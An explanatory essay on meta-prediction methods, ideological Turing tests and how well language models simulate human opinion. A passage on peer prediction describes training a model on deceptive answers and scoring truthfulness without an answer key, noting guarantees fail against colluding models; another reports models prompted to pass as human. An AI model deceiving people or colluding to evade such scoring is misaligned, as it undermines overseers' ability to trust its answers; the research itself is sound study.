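*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) showed when knowing what others will answer would be a sign of expertise. Its rule is to choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than respondents predicted. In the paper's example, 35% of people answer no but respondents predicted only 25%, so the rule chooses "no" even though most people answer yes. When the researchers put this question to actual respondents, most said yes and expected almost everyone to agree, while those who said no expected to be in the minority.

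The rule should work because an answer attracts more votes if it is true than if it is false. For example, 60% of people might say Philadelphia is the capital because it is a large and famous city, whereas 90% would say so if it really were the capital. People know roughly how the vote would go in each case but are unsure whether Philadelphia is the capital, so they predict that between 60% and 90% will say yes. The actual vote of 60% is below nearly everyone's prediction, so the correct answer, no, gets more votes than expected. More generally, anyone who thinks the correct answer might be false will underestimate its votes.

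Asking people how confident they are can't replace asking for predictions. Prelec and colleagues prove this with a pair of constructed cases, the Philadelphia question and a question about whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. The votes and the confidence levels are identical:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share saying yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
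| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted share saying yes | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

No method that uses only votes and confidence could get both questions right. People's predictions of others' answers distinguish the two questions, because those predictions depend on what people believe would happen if the answer were different.

The same model gives the strongest theoretical reason to treat accurate meta-predictions as a mark of knowledge. Let a be the share who say yes in the actual world, c the share who would say yes in the other world, and p the probability that a respondent gives to the actual world. Her prediction is

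p × a + (1 − p) × c

and it misses the true share by (1 − p) × (c − a). Everyone faces the same a and c, so the size of the miss depends only on 1 − p, the probability she gives to the wrong answer. In the constructed Philadelphia case, a is 67% and c is 95%. Respondents who say no give the truth a probability of five-sixths and predict that 71% will say yes, which is 5 points too high. Respondents who say yes give the truth a probability of one-third and predict 86%, which is 19 points too high. Ranking these people by how well they predict others would rank them by how strongly they believe the correct answer.

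### What the rule assumes, and how well it does

The proof assumes that respondents all know how the vote would go in each possible world, start from the same background information, and update on their private signals by Bayes' rule. It also assumes that the signals are independent once the truth is fixed and that the group is infinitely large. With more than two possible answers, several can be more popular than predicted. The researchers then need a more complicated formula and must assume that the people who choose an answer give it a higher probability than anyone else does.

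Real respondents fall short of this, but some of their errors do little harm. If people find the prediction too hard and put 50%, the result moves towards the majority vote. People may also exaggerate how many others agree with them, but this need not change the verdict. Suppose everyone in the first example moves their prediction halfway towards total agreement with their own side. The average predicted share for yes falls from 75% to 70%, which is still above the actual 65%. The rule would be more likely to fail if only one side exaggerated.

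Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 yes-or-no judgments about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and artwork prices. Overall, it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, where the average predictions fell between 40% and 60% for 81% of the questions, so the rule had few chances to overturn a majority.

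The art prices show how the surprisingly popular rule can correct a shared bias. Expensive works are rare, so it is sensible for someone who doesn't recognise a painting to guess that it is cheap. A majority vote then counts that same background knowledge once for every voter. When shown a $100,000 work, the average art professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority did so only 10% of the time. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed to judge a work "expensive" from 50% to about 25%.

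If the available evidence points the wrong way, the rule will choose the wrong answer, since it can only recover what some respondents have reason to believe. It also has much less to offer if nobody in the group is well informed, and forecasts of sport and elections seem to bear this out. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, compared the rule with majority vote and with the forecasts of FiveThirtyEight, a website that used statistical models:

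| Events and respondents | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games, all students | 53.9% | 51.4% | 62.0% |
| The same games, top scorers on a football quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| 110 US elections, all respondents | 79.1% | 80.0% | 86.4% |
| The same elections, self-described experts | 77.3% | 71.8% | 86.4% |
| The same elections, top scorers on a politics quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
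| 465 basketball games, mostly knowledgeable fans | 65.9% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

The rule slightly outperformed majority vote in every group that had scored well on a knowledge test. Its largest advantage was 3.1 percentage points, or three or four elections. Compared with majority vote, it did worst among people who merely called themselves extremely knowledgeable. The rule relies on an informed minority, which may not exist when people are predicting events, because no one can know the result of next week's game in the way that some people know about Harrisburg.

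### Picking out experts without a track record

In *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020) use meta-predictions to decide how much weight each person should get, whereas the surprisingly popular rule uses them to select an answer. Every forecaster states the probability that something is true and predicts the average probability that others will state. The person's weight is the gap between the two numbers, because in their model the gap grows with the strength of the person's private evidence. Someone who expects the average to match her own forecast gets no weight, because she has added nothing to common knowledge.

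Suppose three people judge a statement that is in fact false:

| | Own probability | Expected average of others | Gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 60% | 58% | 2 | 0.04 |
| Forecaster B | 65% | 60% | 5 | 0.10 |
| Forecaster C | 10% | 53% | 43 | 0.86 |

The simple average is 45%, while the weighted average is 17.5%, which is much closer to the truth. The formula would give C the same weight if she were a crank who wrongly believed she had spotted a popular error. The method depends on such people being rarer than real experts, or at least on their mistakes cancelling out.

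Martinie and colleagues tested their method on 500 true-or-false science statements from US school material, with 459 participants who each judged 100 of them. They scored forecasts from 0 to 100 by squared error. They pushed the combined forecasts towards 0% or 100%, because averages of people's probabilities tend to be too cautious. Their method scored 6.2 points higher than a simple average adjusted the same way. The gain was about 9 points on the hardest statements, where knowledge probably varied most, and was not statistically significant on the easiest. The method did no better than a simple average on college basketball forecasts, where there seemed to be no experts.

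A person can score well on this measure without an accurate meta-prediction. C earns her weight by disagreeing with what she expects others to say, and her gap would still be 43 points if the others' true average were 70%. *Whose data can we trust*, a 2019 study of survey data, comes closer to testing prediction itself. To identify credible respondents, it uses the prediction part of Prelec's score to measure how close each person's prediction comes to the actual distribution. A credible respondent may not be an expert, since someone can answer carefully while knowing little about the subject.

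McCoy and Prelec fit a statistical model of how private signals produce both respondents' own answers and their predictions of others' answers. They use it to estimate each respondent's expertise across several questions without knowing the correct answers. The model performed well against other statistical models on data from seven studies.

### Paying forecasters to predict other forecasters

Some forecasts can never be checked, such as how many people would have died of COVID-19 if the United States had adopted a different policy. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing skilled forecasters into two separate teams and paying each person according to how close her forecast is to the other team's median. If she expects the other team to research the question carefully and get near the truth, her best strategy is to do the same.

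Other strategies are stable too. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can write 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three agree. Any of the three numbers is stable, because once all three choose it, nobody gains by switching alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna will always do the work, and expect careful work to lead to the same number, only 500 million remains stable. The scheme therefore needs forecasters with good records and a reputation for effort, and measures against collusion.

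Reciprocal scoring also treats private knowledge differently than Prelec's Bayesian truth serum does. Someone who knows that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania, but expects the other team to believe it is Philadelphia, scores higher under reciprocal scoring by forecasting Philadelphia. To address this, Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share information freely. If each member of a 50-person team has an independent 10% chance of finding some fact, the probability that the whole team misses it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The members' chances are less likely to be independent when the fact is in an untranslated article in an uncommon language, the example Karger and colleagues give.

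In an experiment, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities that would be known within weeks, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices. One group competed for prizes based on how close they came to the actual outcomes. Another competed to match a panel of "superforecasters", people who had excelled in earlier forecasting tournaments. A control group had no incentive to be accurate. The median standardised error against the actual outcomes (lower is better) was −0.53 for the group rewarded on outcomes, −0.52 for the group rewarded for matching the panel, and −0.34 for the control group. A second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, slightly favoured the group rewarded on outcomes.

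People given an incentive to predict skilled forecasters' answers were about as accurate about real outcomes as people given an incentive to predict the outcomes themselves. This result compares groups under different incentives, so it does not show that the individuals who came closest to the panel's answers also knew the most. The participants were also predicting experts, whose views should be close to the truth, whereas predicting a general population often means predicting its mistakes.

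The researchers then had two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimate US deaths from COVID-19 under eleven separate policies and two packages of policies. The teams' forecasts converged, but the method rewards agreement, so convergence is weak evidence of accuracy. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend the method for long-range risks, where there may be no other way to score a forecast in time for it to be useful.

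### Does the argument apply to language models?

In the two-world model, a person hasn't seen the votes on Philadelphia, so she can predict them well only if she has a good idea of whether Philadelphia is the capital. A language model, however, has read many other people's answers, including polls, quiz results and articles about common misconceptions. If its training text contained the result of the vote, it could predict 65% whatever probability p it gave to the right answer. Its error would no longer be (1 − p) × (c − a), and we could infer nothing about p from an accurate prediction.

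Dawes's argument is also weaker here. A person's own answer is evidence about a group because that person belongs to it. Krueger and Clement compare it to a blue chip drawn from an urn, which is informative only about that urn. An earlier study that they cite found that people projected their own answers onto the general population and their own gender, but not onto groups they did not belong to. A model that answers almost every exam question correctly is not typical of a class of students, and it would predict their answers badly if it assumed they matched its own. Its answers may be a better guide to those of other models, which learned from much of the same text, but that overlap violates the assumption that signals are independent.

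The evidence on models predicting people does not show the link between knowledge and prediction that the theory suggests. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, models that were weaker at mathematics were mostly better at simulating pupils. Nie and colleagues found that a model's accuracy did not indicate how closely it matched the split in human answers. Neither study asked models for meta-predictions in Prelec's sense, in which the same respondent answers a question and predicts how others will answer it. Still, both suggest that a language model can be good at answering questions without being good at predicting people's answers, and vice versa.

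The argument should hold best for new questions with no published results, where only someone who can see the right answer would notice the popular mistake. Spotting the trick in a new puzzle, for example, makes it easier to predict that most people will fall for it. Even then, a model could recognise a kind of trick that usually fools people, and predict the mistake, without being able to solve the puzzle.

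### Scoring models by how far their answers help to predict others

Researchers have applied a related idea to language models in order to reward truthful answers without an answer key. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction, a family of methods that includes Prelec's serum. Several models answer the same question. One answer serves as the source and another as the target, while a separate model, called the expert even though it may be much weaker, estimates the probability of the target's answer with and without seeing the source's. The source earns

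log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer)

If the expert gives the target's answer a probability of 20% beforehand and 50% after reading the source's answer, the source earns log(0.5/0.2), or 0.92. If a misleading answer lowers the probability to 10%, the source loses 0.69. The answering models take turns as source and target, and each one's final score comes from its turns as the source.

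Qiu and colleagues score models' answers in a way that measures a different skill from predicting disagreement. A model scores well if its answers help a separate predictor, the expert, predict other models' answers. The expert earns its own score, meant to make it report honest probabilities. Giving helpful answers may be related to predicting disagreement because, as they point out, a person who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. But the model's score does not test whether it can make that guess.

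The researchers assembled 37,079 questions from 85 domains, including mathematics, law and medicine. They used the correct answers only afterwards, to measure accuracy. The models ranged from 135 million to 405 billion parameters. Among three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, the larger ones received higher scores.

In another experiment, the researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter version on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score. This second round of training restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. The training also worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly.

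Peer prediction's advantage over direct judging was greatest when the expert was much smaller than the models it was helping to score. Direct judges did worse than random guessing at telling honest answers from deceptive ones when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the models were more than 100 times the expert's size. An expert evidently doesn't need to know the subject well to detect that one answer makes another more likely.

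The exact mathematical guarantee assumes that all the models share the same prior beliefs about how answers go together. Under that assumption, honest answering is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher reward. Models trained on different data will not share those beliefs exactly, so Qiu and colleagues also prove an approximate version for large and varied groups whose beliefs differ within limits. Both results cover a single model that deceives while the others stay honest, but not models that collude.

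## What does passing an ideological Turing test show?

Besides giving percentages, forecasters can show what they know about other people's views by speaking for the other side and seeing whether its members accept them as one of their own. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a test of this kind on the economics website Econlib (2011) and called it the ideological Turing test. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell which is which. In Caplan's version, someone states a view they disagree with, and people who really hold that view try to spot the impostor.

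Caplan was responding to another economist, Paul Krugman, who had told an interviewer that liberals can explain what conservatives think because they listen to them, while conservatives cannot do the same for liberals. Caplan thought this claim was self-congratulatory but testable. He proposed joining a chat room with five liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was not a liberal. Krugman would take the same test with libertarian readers. Caplan, a libertarian, offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman, reasoning that economics students have to learn Krugman's worldview, but not Caplan's, to get their degrees.

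The test rests on the assumption that anyone who can pass as a believer understands the belief. Caplan calls the ability to state opposing views as well as their proponents do a symptom of "objectivity and wisdom", and LessWrong, a discussion forum, describes a pass as a sign of understanding an ideology "on a deep level". He also argues that a position is less likely to be correct if people can explain it accurately and still reject it, and more likely to be correct if learning to explain it almost always leads people to accept it. This second argument is weaker, because people who already lean towards a view are the most likely to study it.

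A reader commented on Caplan's post that someone can parrot an opponent's argument without understanding why the opponent holds it. An hour of questions would make parroting harder, since an impostor would soon run out of prepared lines, but none of the political experiments below included questioning.

### Experiments with political opponents

Robyn Dawes, who defended people's use of their own answers as evidence about others, ran a test close to Caplan's four decades earlier. Caplan quotes the psychologist Clark McCauley's account of it in *A Hawk-Dove Ideological Turing Test*, on the blog Bet On It. In 1972, Dawes, Singer and Lemons recruited students who supported the Vietnam War ("hawks") and students who opposed it ("doves"). Each student wrote statements that a typical hawk on campus would endorse and statements that a typical dove would endorse. A second group of hawks then accepted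 or rejected the hawk statements, and a second group of doves did the same with the dove statements.

| | Written by their own side | Written by the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk statements that hawks rejected | 11 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| Dove statements that doves rejected | 8 of 40 | 9 of 40 |

The judges mostly rejected statements for being too extreme. McCauley concludes that doves exaggerated how extreme the typical hawk was, while hawks showed only a weak tendency to exaggerate about doves. Even the larger gap is only five statements, or about 1.2 standard errors if each statement is an independent observation.

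In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) ran a much larger version in the UK on veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. They recruited 600 writers, 100 from each side of each topic. Each writer gave three reasons that someone on their own side might offer and three that someone on the other side might. Another 1,200 people then rated how strongly they agreed with these reasons, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Ten people from each side rated each reason, without knowing who had written it.

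Raters scored how much they agreed with each argument and were not trying to identify impostors. The passing score was the average rating that holders of a view gave their own side's arguments, rounded to the nearest point on the scale. An imitation passed if a genuine holder of that view gave it at least that score.

| View expressed | Average rating of genuine arguments | Average rating of imitations | Imitations that passed |
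|---|---|---|---|
| For veganism | 6.00 | 5.81 | 71% |
| Against veganism | 4.49 | 4.46 | 71% |
| For Covid-19 vaccines | 5.96 | 5.21 | 54% |
| Against Covid-19 vaccines | 5.57 | 5.00 | 54% |
| For Brexit | 5.23 | 4.97 | 66% |
| Against Brexit | 5.12 | 4.88 | 64% |

The researchers read this as evidence of high mutual understanding, but the pass rates are hard to interpret. The researchers give no pass rate for genuine arguments, many of which must also have fallen below their own side's average. The standard for passing as a non-vegan was also low. Non-vegans gave their own side's arguments an average of 4.49, which rounds down to 4, or "neither agree nor disagree", so a vegan could pass by writing an argument that left non-vegans indifferent.

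Under this criterion, neither side of any topic was clearly better at imitating the other. This counts against both Krugman's claim and Caplan's bet, though neither man was talking about the general public. People who said they often read about a topic, or often discussed it with opponents, did not pass more often than others. If passing reflects understanding, that understanding did not come from the kinds of exposure the researchers had expected to matter.

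### Does passing go with less hostility?

Before writing about veganism or Brexit, participants also rated their opponents' intelligence and morals. Those who passed were somewhat less hostile. On Brexit, 41% of them rejected the idea that their opponents were ignorant, compared with 38% of those who failed.

The result for veganism depends on what counts as a pass. Brand and colleagues also used an absolute criterion, under which an imitation passed only if a rater chose "agree" or "strongly agree". By that criterion, 70% of those who passed rejected the idea that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44% of those who failed. By the relative criterion used in the table above, the figures were 58% and 56%.

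The large gap may have little to do with understanding. Vegans readily agree with arguments for veganism, while non-vegans are lukewarm even about arguments for their own side. As a result, non-vegans met the absolute criterion 71% of the time and vegans only 32%. Comparing those who passed with those who failed therefore largely means comparing non-vegans with vegans. If vegans are more likely to consider their opponents immoral, the gap would appear even if both sides understood each other equally well.

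*The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (Gamba, 2025) found that arguing for the other side, in writing or in a debate, reduced people's hostility towards it. How well they performed made no difference to the reduction, so the attempt itself may be what softens people.

### Pretending to be a Democrat or a Republican

In 2019, the psychologist Adam Mastroianni, with Jason Dana and Kris Nichols, ran a study that came closer to Caplan's idea by asking judges to identify which statements were fake. Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes the study. The researchers asked 902 American partisans to write at least 100 words beginning "I'm a Republican because" or "I'm a Democrat because". They assigned the party at random, so about half the writers had to pretend. Writers earned a bonus if they convinced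 most of their readers. Another 746 partisans each read 16 statements and earned up to $4 for correctly sorting real from fake.

The readers did no better than chance. Neither Democrats nor Republicans could tell real members of their own party from pretenders. Readers also rated the fake statements as just as partisan as the real ones, so the pretenders were neither too moderate nor too extreme. Strong partisans imitated the other side as well as moderates did. The writers' predictions of how many readers they would fool were unrelated to the actual number.

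The real and fake statements did differ, however. A statistical model classified about 70% of them correctly from patterns in their wording, and a later version did better. When the researchers tried GPT-4 as a judge in 2024, it labeled statements as real even more often than people did.

An earlier study, Mike Yeomans's *The straw man effect* (2022), seems to contradict this. Yeomans had supporters and opponents of ObamaCare, the US health care law, describe the most common arguments on each side, and paid them for doing it well. He concluded that partisans had a limited ability to simulate their opponents. More politically sophisticated partisans were better at describing their own side's arguments, but no better at describing the other side's.

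### Why the results seem to conflict

The studies disagree mostly because they counted different things as success. McCauley's account stresses the gap between imitations and genuine statements, while Brand and colleagues stress how many imitations people accepted. In 1972, hawks accepted 24 of the 40 hawk statements that doves had written (60%), and doves accepted 31 of the 40 dove statements that hawks had written (78%). Those rates are no worse than the pass rates in the UK study. In both studies, people who held each view preferred their own side's arguments to the imitations.

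Readers may also fail to spot imitations despite a gap of this kind. Suppose a Leave voter tried to separate genuine arguments for Brexit from imitations using only how much she agreed with each one. The average ratings differ by 0.26 points, but individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.6. If the ratings followed a bell curve, she would be right at most 53% of the time. On arguments for vaccines, where the gap was widest, the maximum would be about 60%.

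What a pass shows also depends on the question judges are asked. A hawk asked whether he agrees with a statement will reject it if it goes too far. A Republican asked whether a real Republican wrote a statement may say yes even if he thinks it goes too far, because some Republicans are extreme. Asking judges whether they agree therefore tests whether the imitator has found a common version of the view, while asking whether the statement is real or fake tests only whether someone might plausibly hold it.

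A student writing a statement for the typical hawk has to decide how strongly to word it, and may go too far. A list of reasons leaves less room for exaggeration, and the UK researchers reduced this further by putting every reason into the first person and cutting sarcasm and insults. One writer had described opponents of vaccination as "idiots" who think they will become magnetic, but raters saw only "I think I will become magnetic or have trackers in me". The editing kept the writer's contempt from putting raters off, but it also removed evidence of how the writer sees the other side.

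The ObamaCare study is easier to reconcile with Mastroianni's than their conclusions suggest. In both, people were poor at telling genuine arguments from imitations, and software found differences that people missed. Yeomans used the software as the standard and concluded that partisans misrepresent each other, whereas Mastroianni and colleagues used human readers and concluded that partisans do not. One conflict remains, because imitators in 1972 tended to be too extreme, while imitations of arguments about ObamaCare were less extreme than the real ones. The topics, decades and measures of extremity all differ, so it is hard to tell which explains the conflict.

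Even so, passing is not very demanding. Almost every American knows which party wants to restrict immigration and which one supports abortion rights, and 100 words leave little room to say more. A pass also shows only that the imitation is about as good as what ordinary believers write when asked, and they may not explain themselves very well. One reader of Mastroianni's study objected that anyone can write "I am a Republican", so a fair test would let judges ask why.

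### A sociologist among physicists

The sociologist Harry Collins has taken a test with real questions, in a field whose views people don't learn from the news. In 1972, he began interviewing physicists who search for gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space. From the mid-1990s, he spent about a decade attending nearly all their conferences and talking physics with them over meals. He could not do the calculations or help build the detectors.

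In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016) describes two tests of what he had learned. In the first, a gravitational-wave physicist put seven technical questions to another physicist in the field and to Collins. Nine other gravitational-wave physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was from Collins. Seven could not tell which, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

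He repeated the exercise in 2015 with eight new questions, after several years of much less contact with the field. One asked whether researchers could separate two overlapping signals from identical pairs of neutron stars that merged a second apart. This time the markers scored each answer from 1 ("does not know GW physics") to 4 ("knows GW physics"), for a maximum of 32. Collins included other physicists from the same department and social scientists who knew his work, and had people with different levels of expertise mark the answers:

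| Who answered | Marked by gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by other social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 |
| Other physicists | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |

The specialist markers scored Collins close to their colleagues and far above physicists from neighbouring fields. Only three specialists answered and four marked, so the two-point gap between Collins and the specialists may be due to chance. Markers who knew nothing of the field, by contrast, gave everyone about the same score, so an impostor could have passed with almost any answer. Mastroianni's readers belonged to the parties they were judging, but party membership may not make someone an expert on what fellow members believe.

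Collins got one question partly wrong. When asked why engineers might build a detector underground, he gave most weight to wind, which changes the density of the air and therefore its gravitational pull on the detector's mirrors. That had been the accepted view a decade earlier, but physicists had since decided that small ripples in the ground were the serious problem. Collins at first thought the physicists were mistaken. His knowledge had come from taking part in their conversations, and it went out of date when he stopped.

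### Is fluent talk a kind of understanding?

Collins calls the kind of expertise he had acquired "interactional", as opposed to the "contributory" expertise of people who do the work. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) argue that a community's language grows out of what its members do and would decay if they stopped doing it, but that an individual can learn the language by talking with them, without joining in the practice. They argue that such a person understands the practice and can judge technical questions as well as a practitioner can, although she cannot do the work herself. Managers of scientific projects and referees of papers outside their own speciality are in much the same position.

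The boldest version, which Collins and Evans call the strong interactional hypothesis, holds that no test using language alone could distinguish someone with full interactional expertise from a practitioner. They did not really believe it when they began testing whether blind people could pass as sighted in conversation. They expected the imitation to break down at some point and were surprised when it did not. Colour-blind people also passed as people with normal colour vision, according to an interview with Collins quoted in Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008). Both groups have spent their lives among people who talk about what they see.

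The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that intelligence requires a body that can move around and deal with the world. One reply cited the neurologist Oliver Sacks's patient Madeleine, who was severely disabled from birth but spoke fluently. Dreyfus and the philosopher Evan Selinger answered that Madeleine still had a body with a front and a back, and so had some of the experience on which language depends. In *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, Collins (2004) accepts that a language depends on the bodies of the community that speaks it, but argues that an individual can learn it without having such a body. Collins had earlier given the example of a lion brought up among people, which might learn to talk about chairs as we do even though lions cannot sit on them.

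Other critics question whether talk is ever enough. Rodrigo Ribeiro found that people with deeper immersion in a practice understood it better. Collins and Evans respond that these people also hear more of the talk, so either could explain the finding. Their own hypothesis, that talk can be enough, is hard to test for a similar reason. A researcher could confirm it only by showing that someone who passed had learned only from language, and refute it only by showing that someone who failed had had every chance to learn. *On interactional expertise* makes a different objection, that Collins stretches the concept until sociologists, activists, journalists and some science administrators all count as equally knowledgeable.

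Part of the dispute is about what "understanding" means. Collins and Evans define it as something tested "in conversation or question-and-answer", so anyone who passes a thorough enough conversational test understands by definition. Their claim about technical judgement is more substantive. When a physicist asks whether ten times more laser power would improve a detector at every frequency, the candidate may never have heard that case discussed, so a good answer is evidence that they can apply what they know to new cases. It is much stronger evidence of this than a statement of why someone is a Republican.

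If Collins is right, language models' lack of a body and of practical experience does not rule out understanding, even though they have learned from language alone. But in the 1990s Collins held that computers could not be intelligent because they could not be socialised, meaning that they could not join a community and learn by taking part in its conversation. Reading what a community writes is not the same as taking part. In 1996 Joe Weber, a pioneer of gravitational-wave research, published a paper that claimed to link gravitational waves with bursts of gamma rays. The paper looked respectable, and almost twenty years later it still passed the automatic screening of a large preprint server. But when Collins asked physicists about it, he found that he was the only person who had read it, because Weber had lost all credibility with them. Someone who knew the field only through its papers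 might have predicted a dispute where there was none.

### Language models in Turing's test

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, gave language models the original test, in which the model has to pass as a person of any kind. Each judge exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes and then decided which was the person. The 284 participants, who were psychology students and paid online workers, played 1,023 games. A machine that was indistinguishable from a person would be judged to be the person in half its games.

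| System | Won with persona prompt | Won without persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 21% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | not tested | 23% |

The models passed only when given the persona prompt. The prompt without a persona also told them to pass as human and included a summary of recent news. The persona prompt added instructions to play an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games and does not know very much. It also told the models to use some slang, leave out full stops at the end of sentences and keep most replies under five words. The researchers chose this prompt after comparing five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study.

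They consider it "a distinction without a difference" whether the credit belongs to the model or to the people who wrote the prompt, because developers could train a model to behave this way by default. That is reasonable if the question is whether a machine can replace a person in a short chat. The distinction matters more in an ideological Turing test, which is supposed to reveal what the imitator knows. A model given only a tone of voice still has to supply the beliefs, but if the prompt explains what opponents of vaccination fear and which arguments they find convincing, a pass mostly shows that whoever wrote the prompt understands those opponents.

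Judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often explained their verdicts by the witness's writing style, a surface cue that can fool a judge. Judges who decided a witness was human because it did not know something tended to be right, which suggests that the models showed too much knowledge to be convincing. Models have the same trouble imitating weaker students, because passing as a typical person requires identifying what that person doesn't know.

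When GPT-4.5 was given the persona, judges chose it over the real person as the human nearly three times out of four. An exact copy of a person would have been chosen only half the time, so GPT-4.5 must have matched the judges' idea of a person better than actual people did. The same could happen with political views. If Republicans found a model's imitation of a Republican more convincing than most real Republicans, it would probably be because the model had learned what they expect a Republican to sound like, which can differ from what most Republicans think.

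Jones and Bergen's judges were trying to spot a machine, not someone with different beliefs, and GPT-4 took part in Mastroianni's study only as a judge. To test models on political views, a researcher could mix statements that a model wrote as a Republican with statements by real Republicans and by Democrats pretending to be Republicans, and have Republicans judge them all. The judges would have to be asked whether the author holds the view, not whether the author is a person or a machine, because a model could describe the view perfectly and still be identified as a machine by its punctuation. If the judges also accepted the Democrats' statements, they would not be setting a high standard, and a model's pass would show less.

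### One convincing believer or a whole population

Passing an ideological Turing test requires expressing one view convincingly, whereas forecasting percentages requires estimating how many people in a group hold each view. Someone can do either without the other. To pass as a Republican who supports the death penalty, a writer needs a reason that such people find natural, such as that murderers deserve to die. She doesn't need to know that 84% of Republicans and Republican-leaning independents support it. A pollster may know that figure but be unable to write a paragraph that a supporter would recognise as his own view.

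The test also rewards an imitator for sticking to the most common version of a view. Suppose that 60% of a policy's supporters give fairness as their main reason, 30% give safety and 10% give cost. An imitator who always argues from fairness will sound genuine every time, even though she leaves out the 40% of supporters who care most about safety or cost. A judge who read one statement at a time would not notice the omission, but a researcher who counted her reasons over a hundred attempts would.

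Imitation is a better test than forecasting of whether a model knows a group's cruxes, provided that the judges can ask questions. A forecaster can recall that half of the death penalty's supporters believe it deters serious crime without knowing whether their support depends on that belief. Judges can ask an imitator whether she would still support the death penalty if studies proved that it deters no one. If most supporters would keep their position, as Gross and Ellsworth's review suggests, an imitator who immediately changed sides would look suspicious. One answer proves little, because some real supporters might change sides too. With many imitations, a researcher could compare the share who change sides with the share among real supporters. Emulation, in which a model answers a question repeatedly as different members of a group, produces such a share, so it tests the imitation and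 the predicted percentages together.

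## How well do language models predict the way people divide?

Much of the interest in simulated opinion goes back to *Out of One, Many* (2023), in which the political scientist Lisa Argyle and colleagues used GPT-3 to imitate American voters. They wrote a short first-person description of each participant in a long-running election survey, with details such as race, age and party, and had the model complete a sentence about how that person had voted. The simulated votes came close to the reported ones in three presidential elections. GPT-3's training text ended before the most recent of these, the 2020 election, so it could not have included the result. However, most Americans vote for their own party's candidate, so anyone who read the descriptions could have predicted most of the votes.

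In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar and colleagues gave several models questions from Pew's surveys without assigning them a persona, and compared their answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. The models' answers differed from the US public's about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' answers on climate change differ from each other. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group did not eliminate the difference.

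Later studies used different questions, models and measures, so their results are hard to combine. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) cites several in which simulated answers varied too little or represented minorities less accurately.

### Twenty datasets on one scale

Hu and colleagues built SIMBENCH so researchers could compare models on the same tests. It combines 20 datasets with participants from more than 130 countries. Some questions are about what people would do, such as whether they would switch a train from a track with five people on it to a track with two. Others have people describe themselves, judge something such as a joke, or pick the right answer to a factual question. The benchmark has 7,167 test cases that each cover all of a dataset's participants and 6,343 that each cover one group,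 such as people aged 30 to 49.

The researchers tested 45 models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. These are some of the scores, on the scale where a uniform guess gets 0:

| Model | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Post-trained | 40.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Post-trained | 34.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Post-trained | 34.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | Post-trained | 28.4 |
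| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | Post-trained | 27.6 |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion (the best base model) | Base | 15.9 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | Base | −0.7 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | Post-trained | −21.4 |

Most of the models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best score, 40.8, which means its average error was about 59% of the uniform guess's. If the uniform guess were off by 0.30, a forecast of that quality would be off by about 0.18. The newest models tested date from the first half of 2025, so these scores are for an earlier generation.

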